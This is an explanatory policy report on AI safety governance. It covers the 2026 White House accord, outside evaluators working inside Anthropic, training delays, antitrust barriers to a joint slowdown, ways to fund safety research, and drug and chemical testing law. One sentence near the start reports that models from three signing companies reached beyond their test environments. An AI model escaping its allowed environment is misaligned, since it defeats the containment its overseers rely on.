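The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, also creates no legal requirements, but it is more specific than the 2023 commitments on some points. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies should monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensure they do not hack into other systems. Three of the signers had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Outside auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. None of the promised controls specifies an amount of safety research.

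President Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu reported.

Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on October 15 it announced that METR had started. It said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR sent six people, who have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it.

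The first results of such access appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable motive, since a public guide to faster AI research would speed up the race. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it described what was missing where it could. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who cannot see it have to rely on METR's interpretation.

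At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

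Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because releasing a model late can lose a company many customers, but AI research hardly slowed since Anthropic's researchers continued their other work.

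The 14-day wait could do more. Lifland's median estimates, which have very wide ranges, are that keeping to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic did so. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so he has no wish to make small steps look sufficient, but he considers the wait worthwhile, partly as practice for a longer one. Amodei wants a law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first, which on Lifland's estimate would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

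Altman and Brockman proposed limits on November 30 that would require every laboratory to show that its safeguards are adequate before its AI could go further beyond human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing his company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while improving its models in ways that perplexity does not measure.

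| Step | In force? | What outsiders can check | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Whether a company names an auditor and a board committee | How well the controls work, unless somebody publishes the audit |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Since October 2026 | METR's conclusions and its notes on redactions | Most of the evidence behind them |
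| Anthropic's training delay | Yes | Very little | When training would otherwise have begun |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced as an experiment | The release date of a model | How staff use the model before release |
| OpenAI's capability limits | No, only proposed | Published perplexity scores | Whether a company improved its models in other ways |

A company could game a training delay in the same way as a spending floor. If its training run were late for ordinary reasons, it could call the delay a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and evaluators inside the company are in a good position to notice if it ever does.

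### The race to the top

In Amodei's theory, which he calls the race to the top, one company's voluntary steps can make the whole industry safer. A careful company publishes its safety techniques for others to use. Its good practices attract talented people, so competitors copy the practices to win those people back. Its analyses of risk also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei admits a tension, because the example works best if the careful company is also the leading one, and leading speeds up everyone else.

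The events of September fit the theory fairly well. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators mid-month, and about two weeks later five other companies promised outside audits. But those companies had also just had a series of embarrassing incidents, and the president was asking for their signatures, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's example contributed. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions.

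Karpf, who teaches and writes about technology and politics, believes that Amodei means what he says but that the industry still should not regulate itself. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic also asks the government to require everyone to perform the tests and audits that Anthropic already performs, which would burden its competitors more. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and Karpf adds that Amodei would have put off taking the company public if he were worried enough.

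Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that supervisors sit in banks because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He expects evaluators without that power to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He argues that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's backers are not independent, and that those who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

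A month after Karpf wrote, Anthropic published a rule that evaluators must not depend on it financially. The rule addresses part of the Andersen comparison, but not the temptation to change employers. People already move between Anthropic and METR, as Benton did when he left Anthropic. Anthropic can also still end the arrangement. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A law requiring access would remove that objection, and Amodei now asks for one.

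### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

A company that agrees with its competitors to delay their models takes a legal risk. American competition law, mainly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less is a classic example because it leaves customers with less choice and higher prices. The biologists who halted their experiments in 1974 had little reason to worry about this because they were not selling competing products.

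A good motive is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition was unsafe. AI companies that jointly postponed releasing their models would risk a similar ruling. Courts are more lenient toward shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models carries much less legal risk than one on when to release them.

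On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks difficult to prove, because executives may hold and state the same opinion without agreeing to anything. But even a weak case can make companies cautious, since plaintiffs who win under antitrust laws receive three times their losses. Eleven days after the suit, all four companies promised in the accord to meet regularly about safety standards, with SpaceX's AI division signing as xAI. Informal encouragement from the White House does not legalize an agreement that violates antitrust laws.

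Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can share methods for detecting dangerous behavior without much legal risk, but the limits Amodei wants on the rate of progress would be much riskier legally.

Most of the competition experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to withdraw, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers. An exemption would stop such suits, but companies might use their safety meetings to protect their prices or keep out new competitors. Congress could avoid both problems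 by setting the pace by law, because companies that each obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

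## How a mandate to fund safety research can be designed

A government that thinks companies spend too little on safety research can make them pay for it with a spending floor, a levy or a duty to test. It can also offer a tax credit, which makes the research cheaper but does not require companies to do any.

Under a spending floor, the company spends the money itself. Its managers choose the projects, its employees do most of the work, and it reports the total spent to a regulator. It can keep the results secret unless the law requires publication. A floor suits research that needs unreleased models and huge amounts of compute, which few outsiders have, but it lets managers favor work that helps their own products.

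Under a levy, companies pay into a fund whose board awards grants, usually to researchers at universities and nonprofits, who publish what they find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that many experts doubt whether refining current safety methods will be enough for more capable systems. A company has little reason to pay for research that might replace the methods its products depend on, but an independent board could fund it. The weakness of a levy is that a grant doesn't help researchers if the companies deny them access to the models.

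A duty to test does not specify how much a company must spend. A regulator lists the questions, and the company pays for the tests that answer them. The company may also have to wait for approval before selling the product, as drug makers do. This produces evidence about the known dangers of one product, but little general knowledge.

With a tax credit, the company does the research first and then subtracts part of the cost from its taxes, so taxpayers bear that part. A company that owes no tax gains nothing unless the government pays the credit in cash.

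| Choice | Spending floor | Levy | Duty to test | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those above a size threshold | The whole industry, or its largest firms | Those that sell a listed product | Those that choose to claim |
| Base | Revenue, research budget or compute | Revenue, research budget or compute | Each product | Safety research the firm reports |
| Rate | A minimum share | A percentage charge | Whatever the tests cost | The share of the cost that taxpayers bear |
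| What the definition of safety research settles | What counts toward the floor | What the fund may support | Which tests the firm must do | What earns the credit |
| Who picks the projects | The firm | The fund | The regulator sets the questions | The firm |
| Who may publish | The firm | The researchers | The regulator, within limits on trade secrets | The firm |
| What an auditor checks | How the firm classified its work | What the firm owes and how the fund spent it | Whether the tests were sound | How the firm classified its work |

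### How much of the spending is new

To calculate a mandate's additionality, take the firm's reported safety spending, then subtract relabelled work and what the firm would have spent anyway. Suppose a company has a research budget of $12 billion and spends $0.6 billion of it on safety. A new law sets a floor of one third, so the company must report $4 billion. It relabels $1 billion of ordinary product work as safety research. The new research is worth:

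$4 billion − $1 billion − $0.6 billion = $2.4 billion

Real safety research has still grown fivefold, from $0.6 billion to $3 billion, although its true share of the budget is 25 percent rather than 33. A lower floor would be much less effective. At 10 percent, the company would have to report $1.2 billion, and it could achieve the whole increase by relabelling.

A 1 percent levy on the same budget would raise $120 million. The company pays in cash, so it cannot meet the charge by relabelling. But the floor still produces 20 times as much new research, and a levy would need a rate of 20 percent to match it. The gap in public benefit is probably less than twentyfold, because every company can use what the fund's researchers publish, while the company may keep much of its own $2.4 billion of research secret. A levy can also add nothing to total research if the company cuts its own safety budget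 by $120 million because the fund now does that work. Researchers who want grants can also relabel their existing projects as safety research.

Economists have measured relabelling in ordinary corporate research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examines a program that cut a company's income tax rate to 15 percent if it spent a large enough share of its revenue on research and development. The normal rate for domestic companies was 33 percent until 2008 and 25 percent afterward. The threshold was at first 5 percent of revenue, and later 3, 4 or 6 percent depending on company size. Many companies reported spending right at the threshold, where their other administrative expenses also dropped sharply. This suggests that they had reported ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of the reported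 research was relabelled, about the same share as the $1 billion out of $4 billion in the example.

The share of spending that companies relabel could be higher in AI, since safety research is harder to tell apart from other research than research is from office expenses. It could also be lower, because a regulator would have only a few large companies to watch. Chen and colleagues compare the Chinese threshold with an ordinary tax credit. They find that a credit stimulates research more cheaply where companies seldom relabel, but that a threshold can do better where relabelling is common, because officials can concentrate their audits on the companies that say they have reached it.

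The same invented company shows how a tax credit can waste money. Suppose a 20 percent credit leads it to add $100 million of real safety research to its existing $600 million, and it again relabels $1 billion of other work. It reports $1.7 billion and claims $340 million, so taxpayers pay $3.40 for each new dollar of research. Limiting the credit to increases over the previous year would reduce the claim to $220 million, of which $200 million would be for the relabelled work.

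A spending minimum can lead companies that already exceed it to spend less. Since 2014, Indian companies with profits above 50 million rupees have had to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over three years on social causes, according to Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* Dharmapala and Khanna, two legal scholars, found that companies below 2 percent raised their spending, but large companies already above it cut back. Columbia Business School quotes a senior executive who said that giving used to build the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance". The Indian School of Business article *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* also cites extra paperwork and a possible shortage of worthwhile projects as reasons why such companies did not exceed the minimum.

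If the invented AI company reacted this way to a 3 percent floor, it would cut its safety research from $600 million to $360 million, and additionality would be negative. A law could forbid companies to spend less than they did before, but companies that expected such a rule would have a reason to keep their safety budgets small until it passed. Publishing each company's share might work better, since a company could still improve its reputation by exceeding the minimum.

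### The base and the rate

A mandate based on revenue is the easiest to audit, because accountants already check revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of the danger a company poses. A new laboratory can train a very capable model before it has many customers, while an established company may earn most of its money from products that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

A research budget is closer to the activity that creates the risk, but companies have some freedom to decide what counts as research. If the invented company moves $3 billion of training costs into the cost of running its products, without changing any of its work, its research budget falls to $9 billion and its floor to $3 billion. The new safety research it must fund falls from $2.4 billion to $1.4 billion.

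Compute is harder to hide because it depends on physical chips, but an auditor also needs to know what the chips were doing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Using approximate labels, the company has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. This estimate is more recent than the leaks about OpenAI's team.

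Better records seem feasible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says companies could fairly easily track how they divide their compute and how many researchers they have. It suggests that governments collect some of this information in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals, which would address companies' objection that the figures are commercially sensitive. However, a regulator enforcing a floor would still need each company's figure. A compute floor also misses work that depends more on skilled people than on chips, and a company could meet it by running large experiments of little value.

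The base does not determine what a company gives up to make room for safety research. Gan again assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If the laboratory raises the safety share to 14.8 percent by using less compute for customers, the risk falls to 57.7 percent and no capability is delayed. Taking the compute from capability research instead lowers the risk more per unit of compute, because safety knowledge has longer to build up, but customers wait longer for better models.

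In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers reduces risk at a smaller loss than taking it from capability research, if customers could use all the compute freed by ending that research. The reverse is true when capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that compute should come from capability research first. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent. A floor alone would let the company choose where to take the compute from, so a legislature that wanted less capability research would have to limit it directly.

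The best rate also depends on timing. For the same loss to customers, Gan lowers the risk further, to 52.1 percent, by starting safety's share at about 26 percent and cutting it to 5 percent once the laboratory is 30 percent of the way to AI that outperforms top experts. Knowledge gained early makes every later stage safer, and customers lose less from reduced service while models are still weak.

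The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends nearly the opposite order, starting with a floor of about 5 percent of compute and later raising it to about 25 percent. The report recommends starting low because regulators need to try out the rules while the stakes are low enough that nothing terrible happens if companies spend all the safety compute on capability research. The two recommendations are compatible if the trial comes early enough, because Gan's scenario starts only when AI can do all of a laboratory's coding. If a legislature waited until then to begin a 5 percent trial, the rate would be low during the period when a high rate helps most.

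### What counts, and who decides

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capability research. Companies know much more about their own work than regulators do, and most research will probably combine safety and capability work. Training a model to detect its own mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

The AI Futures Project proposes counting compute toward the required minimum only if the company publishes the results and nearly all of the code, or donates the compute to safety nonprofits. A company that used this compute to improve its own models would bear the whole expense and share the improvement with its competitors. Outside auditors would check that publication was complete and decide which details, such as a model's architecture, the company could withhold.

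Requiring publication removes much of the reward for relabelling, but companies may keep their best code and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. A company could also fill its quota with work that is harmless and useless. If some of the published work does improve capabilities, it speeds up every laboratory. The AI Futures Project's alternative is to let companies keep the work private while auditors confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much it improves the companies' models. That would protect secrets better but bring back the problem of defining safety research.

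Finding out how much safety work improves capabilities may be the most valuable thing an auditor can do. Gan tests fixed rules against 13 different assumptions about safety research. If safety work does not improve capabilities, a rule that a regulator chooses without knowing which assumption is correct comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best available rule of its type, even if the research turns out to be much less productive than expected. If it does, the chosen rule can leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. The improvement in capabilities offsets some of customers' losses, so a regulator who knew about it could require more safety research for the same loss.

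### Which companies to cover

One company (the generalist) often builds a general-purpose AI model, and another (the specialist) adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a low safety standard applied only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, the generalist brings the technology to some level of safety and the specialist raises it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's expense grows with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5.

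Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.4. The generalist stops doing safety work because it can still sell its model, and the specialist must bring it up to 0.4. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves all of its safety costs, so it earns more than before. The specialist does all the safety work for a much smaller profit, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

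| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone backfires. Below that range, the generalist would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it ignores the rule. A floor above 0.5 cannot backfire, because it requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some floor backfires.

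In the last row of the table, a floor on both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. Without regulation, each company bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the revenue it brings in, so both stop too soon. They would gain by promising each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking its promise unless the law enforced it. Laufer and colleagues show that floors slightly above what each company would choose alone always leave both better off, and they suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

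The model covers safety that customers notice and pay for. If they paid nothing for it, as may be true of protection against rare disasters, the generalist would not provide any, so a weak rule could not make it do less. The rule in the model also sets a minimum for product safety, not research spending. Its closest parallel among funding mandates is a duty to test that applies only to companies selling finished applications. The developer of the underlying AI model could then leave the safety work to customers who understand that model less well, so such a duty should cover the developer too.

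### How much to spend

Even a well-designed mandate needs a figure. The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much a country should spend on reducing the danger from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, weighs the consumption that people give up now against the lives they might save later. He uses these inputs:

| Input | Baseline value |
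|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone if nobody spends anything | 1 percent, at the end of ten years |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one full year's GDP | Removes half of the removable risk |
| Value of a life | $10 million, about 180 years of average consumption |
| Value of future generations | Zero |

Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk. If a country spends X years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^X percent. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth in total, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

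The best amount to spend depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people today also care about one future generation as large as their own. Jones also draws the inputs at random 10 million times. The average result is 8.1 percent, but in a third of the draws the best amount is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

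These results are higher than Jones's own inputs can justify. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 0.5 percent risk of death is worth $50,000 per person, and no policy in the baseline can remove more risk than that. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years comes to about $134,000, nearly three times that limit. The March 2025 version seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is. With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline saves lives worth about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

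A higher risk would again justify the spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar spent saves lives worth about two dollars. Spending would also be justified if the first few billion dollars did far more good than Jones assumes. This is plausible because the field is small and has obvious work left to do, but nobody has measured it. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

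For a funding mandate, the effect of the first few billion dollars matters more than the best share of GDP to spend on safety research. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. If ten companies like the one in the example were all subject to a one-third floor, they would add $24 billion of new safety research, less than a tenth of that amount.

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. A company would pay this tax on compute for every chip it bought, whatever its use, so officials would not have to judge which of the company's projects were safety research. The fund would have to decide what counted as safety research when it awarded the money, but unlike the company, it would not profit from a loose definition.

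## Laws that make firms test their own products

For decades, governments have required the makers of medicines and chemicals to test their products. That is long enough to compare laws that require the evidence before a product goes on sale with laws that let the company sell first.

### Drug studies after approval

American drug makers must test a new drug on people before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, but these trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. Researchers can therefore answer some safety questions only after many people have taken the drug.

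Before 2007, the FDA could require research after approval in only a few situations, mainly when a company had not tested its drug in children or had won early approval on indirect evidence of benefit. Otherwise, the company could refuse the agency's request for a study. A 2007 law lets the FDA require a study after approval to assess a known serious risk, to investigate signs of one, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when existing data suggest there could be one. The company usually proposes a timetable, with dates for the final study plan, the end of the study and the final report, and it must report its progress every year.

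These studies often change how doctors use a drug. *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined 108 required studies that companies completed in fiscal 2014. The FDA asked for action after 58 of them, nearly always a change to the drug's label, and 32 of those changes concerned safety. When such a study is late, doctors prescribe the drug without any warning it would have led to.

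At the end of September 2024, 30 percent of the 1,636 open required studies were behind schedule or had stopped early, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. The table compares the main types of required studies with studies that companies promised voluntarily. It leaves out 18 required studies of drugs that the FDA approved on animal evidence. Companies can carry out those studies only in an emergency.

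| Type of study | Open | Off schedule | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the benefit of a drug with early approval | 113 | 17% | Losing the approval |
| Investigating a serious risk, under the 2007 law | 885 | 25% | Fines and a charge of misbranding |
| Testing the drug in children | 620 | 41% | A charge of misbranding, but not loss of the approval |
| Voluntary commitment | 386 | 20% | No legal penalty for missing the date |

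Among the required studies, delays are rarest where the FDA can withdraw approval and most common where it can't. Penalties probably explain only part of this pattern, because difficulty recruiting children for trials also delays studies.

Companies appear to keep voluntary promises better than they obey orders, but they can choose to promise easy studies. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* examined commitments for drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 and found that half of the promised clinical trials lasted 1.6 months or less. The researchers could not find a current or final status for nearly half of the commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept them.

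The 25 percent figure for safety studies understates delays, because half of the studies counted as on schedule were not yet due to start. Without those, 40 percent were off schedule. But any list of open studies makes companies look slow, because it excludes finished studies. Tracking the studies required in a single year avoids both problems. Of the 316 studies of all types that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35 percent to its satisfaction by September 2024, and another 6 percent awaited its review. Companies were late with 24 percent and still on schedule with 15 percent. The FDA had released them from the remaining 20 percent, for example because a study was no longer feasible or the company had withdrawn the drug.

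Delays may have become more common. In 2014, companies were late with 7 percent of the 1,256 studies that the FDA had required over the previous seven years. By the same calculation, they were late with 16 percent of 2,091 studies in 2024. Including biological drugs, which the earlier count omitted, would probably have widened the gap, because companies are late with those less often. But the true figure for 2014 may have been higher, because the inspector general found 63 open studies whose status FDA staff had not updated for at least two years.

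### What a late study costs the company

A company that misses a deadline in a safety study breaks the law unless it has good cause. FDA's draft guidance *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023) explains that the cause must be directly related to the missed deadline, outside the company's control and not reasonably foreseeable. Slow enrollment sometimes qualifies, but the departure of the responsible employee does not.

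The fine is at most $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If the company continues to violate the law after a written notice, the fine is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period, with a total limit of $10 million. A company would take about a year to reach that limit, which is less than four days of revenue from a drug with annual sales of $1 billion.

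The FDA can also declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship. This would hurt the company much more, but it would also deprive patients of a drug that may be helping them, so companies have little reason to expect it over a late report. For studies required between 2008 and 2014, the strongest step that the HHS Office of Inspector General recorded was one warning letter. The FDA sent it after writing to the company seven times over 21 months, and closed the case a year later, after the company had corrected the violations.

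### Why American chemicals went untested

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make chemical companies test their products, but only if the agency first found that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The EPA could seldom show a risk without the tests it wanted to require, and it had little information on exposure either.

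About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of them, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each testing rule took between two and ten years to finish. An earlier GAO report, *Toxic Substances* (1991), found that the EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals in the law's first 15 years and had assessed 13 of them.

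The law also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because a company that found evidence of a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately. In 1998 the EPA searched for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above 1 million pounds a year. It looked for six basic kinds of information on toxicity and on what happens to a chemical in the environment. It found all six for only 7 percent of the chemicals and none for 43 percent.

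That year the EPA started a voluntary program instead, and companies agreed to provide basic data on most of these high-volume chemicals. They left out about 300 and could submit existing data or computer predictions in place of new tests. Even so, the program covered many more chemicals than the testing rules, which had been too hard to use.

The EPA had more power over new chemicals under the same law. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before it began manufacturing one. The company did not have to test the chemical first, but the EPA could restrict production until it had enough data. By 2005 companies had submitted notices for about 32,000 new chemicals. They withdrew more than 1,600, sometimes after learning that the EPA planned to require testing or other controls. For more than 1,200 other chemicals, the EPA ordered protections for workers, toxicity tests once production reached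 a certain level, or both.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and named the reform after Senator Frank Lautenberg, one of the three senators who had requested the 2005 report. If the EPA needs test results to review a new chemical or evaluate an old one, it can now order the tests without writing a rule or first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule and decide, before manufacturing of a new chemical begins, whether that chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk.

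The reform left part of the burden on the EPA. Companies still do not have to submit a standard set of tests with a new chemical, and the EPA must still explain why it needs each test it orders. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out an order to test a chemical's effects on bird reproduction because the agency had not adequately justified it on the public record.

### Europe's rule that no data means no market

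Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, which took effect in 2007, a company must register a chemical and submit safety data before making or importing a metric ton or more of it a year. Larger quantities require more data. By May 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already on the market, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

The Food Packaging Forum reports that the European Chemicals Agency had checked 1,952 registrations since 2008 and found important safety information missing in the vast majority. The most common gaps included data on harm to unborn children, genetic damage and long-term effects on aquatic life. According to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), 183 checks in 2016 led to 168 requests for more information (92 percent). In 2017 the agency made such requests in 151 of 222 cases (68 percent).

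These percentages do not describe the average file, because the agency mostly chose chemicals of potential concern, at least in 2017. The Food Packaging Forum also reports on a study by two German authorities that is more informative about widely used chemicals. The study found that only 31 percent of chemicals produced in high volumes had registrations that met the rules. But a file can fail because of one missing study and still contain far more data than the EPA had on most American chemicals.

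The gaps exist partly because a company receives its registration number once its file is formally complete, and the agency judges the quality of the data later, if at all. EU law at first required the agency to check only 5 percent of files, then raised that minimum to 20 percent in 2020. Access to the market therefore depended much more on submitting a file than on the quality of the tests in it. Most companies added the missing data when the agency asked. The agency's review of the past five years found better files but many substances still waiting for a full evaluation, according to EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry.

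### Before and after the first sale

If a drug will earn its maker $30 million a month and the FDA will not approve it without a certain study, finishing that study six months late costs the company $180 million. If the drug is already on sale, the same delay costs at most a fine. The company also puts off paying for the study, and if the results are bad, it gains six more months of sales without a new warning on the label. Even managers who want to know the answer can therefore assign their best staff to other work.

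The evidence from both industries fits this account. Drug makers complete the trials they need for approval but fall behind on many of those due afterward. The EPA had little leverage over companies whose chemicals were already earning money, while European companies filed the data they needed to keep selling.

Requiring firms to complete every test before selling a product would have serious drawbacks. Patients would wait longer for useful drugs, and no trial before approval can be large enough to detect every rare harm. An EPA official told the GAO that some companies withdrew new chemicals because they were unsure they would recover the cost of testing. Some of those chemicals were probably harmless, and a few may have been safer than the ones already in use.

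A regulator can reduce the conflict by making a company begin a study before the first sale and finish it afterward. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a trial to confirm a drug's benefit be under way before it grants early approval. A regulator could also issue a temporary permit that expires unless the company delivers the results. The company would then lose sales if it was late, although the regulator might still hesitate to let the permit expire when many people depend on the product. The testing duties proposed for AI involve the same choice about timing, since a developer has less reason to finish tests quickly once it has released a model.

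### When the company pays for and runs the study

Even a study finished on time can mislead if the company that wants to sell the product designs it. The best-known evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research. It combined 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

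A ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common in industry studies. The interval gives the range of plausible values.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
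| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

At a ratio of 1.27, if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 industry studies would. The industry studies had better blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment) and were about equal on the other standard measures of quality. The bias probably enters elsewhere, for instance when a company compares its drug with a weak alternative or describes a mediocre result generously. Part of the difference could also have nothing to do with bias, if companies are good at choosing which products deserve a large trial.

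The evidence on harms, which matters most for safety research, is the weakest. Only four papers compared results on harms, and Cochrane rated that evidence very low in quality. The confidence interval is wide enough to include both a large bias in the sponsor's favor and a moderate one against it.

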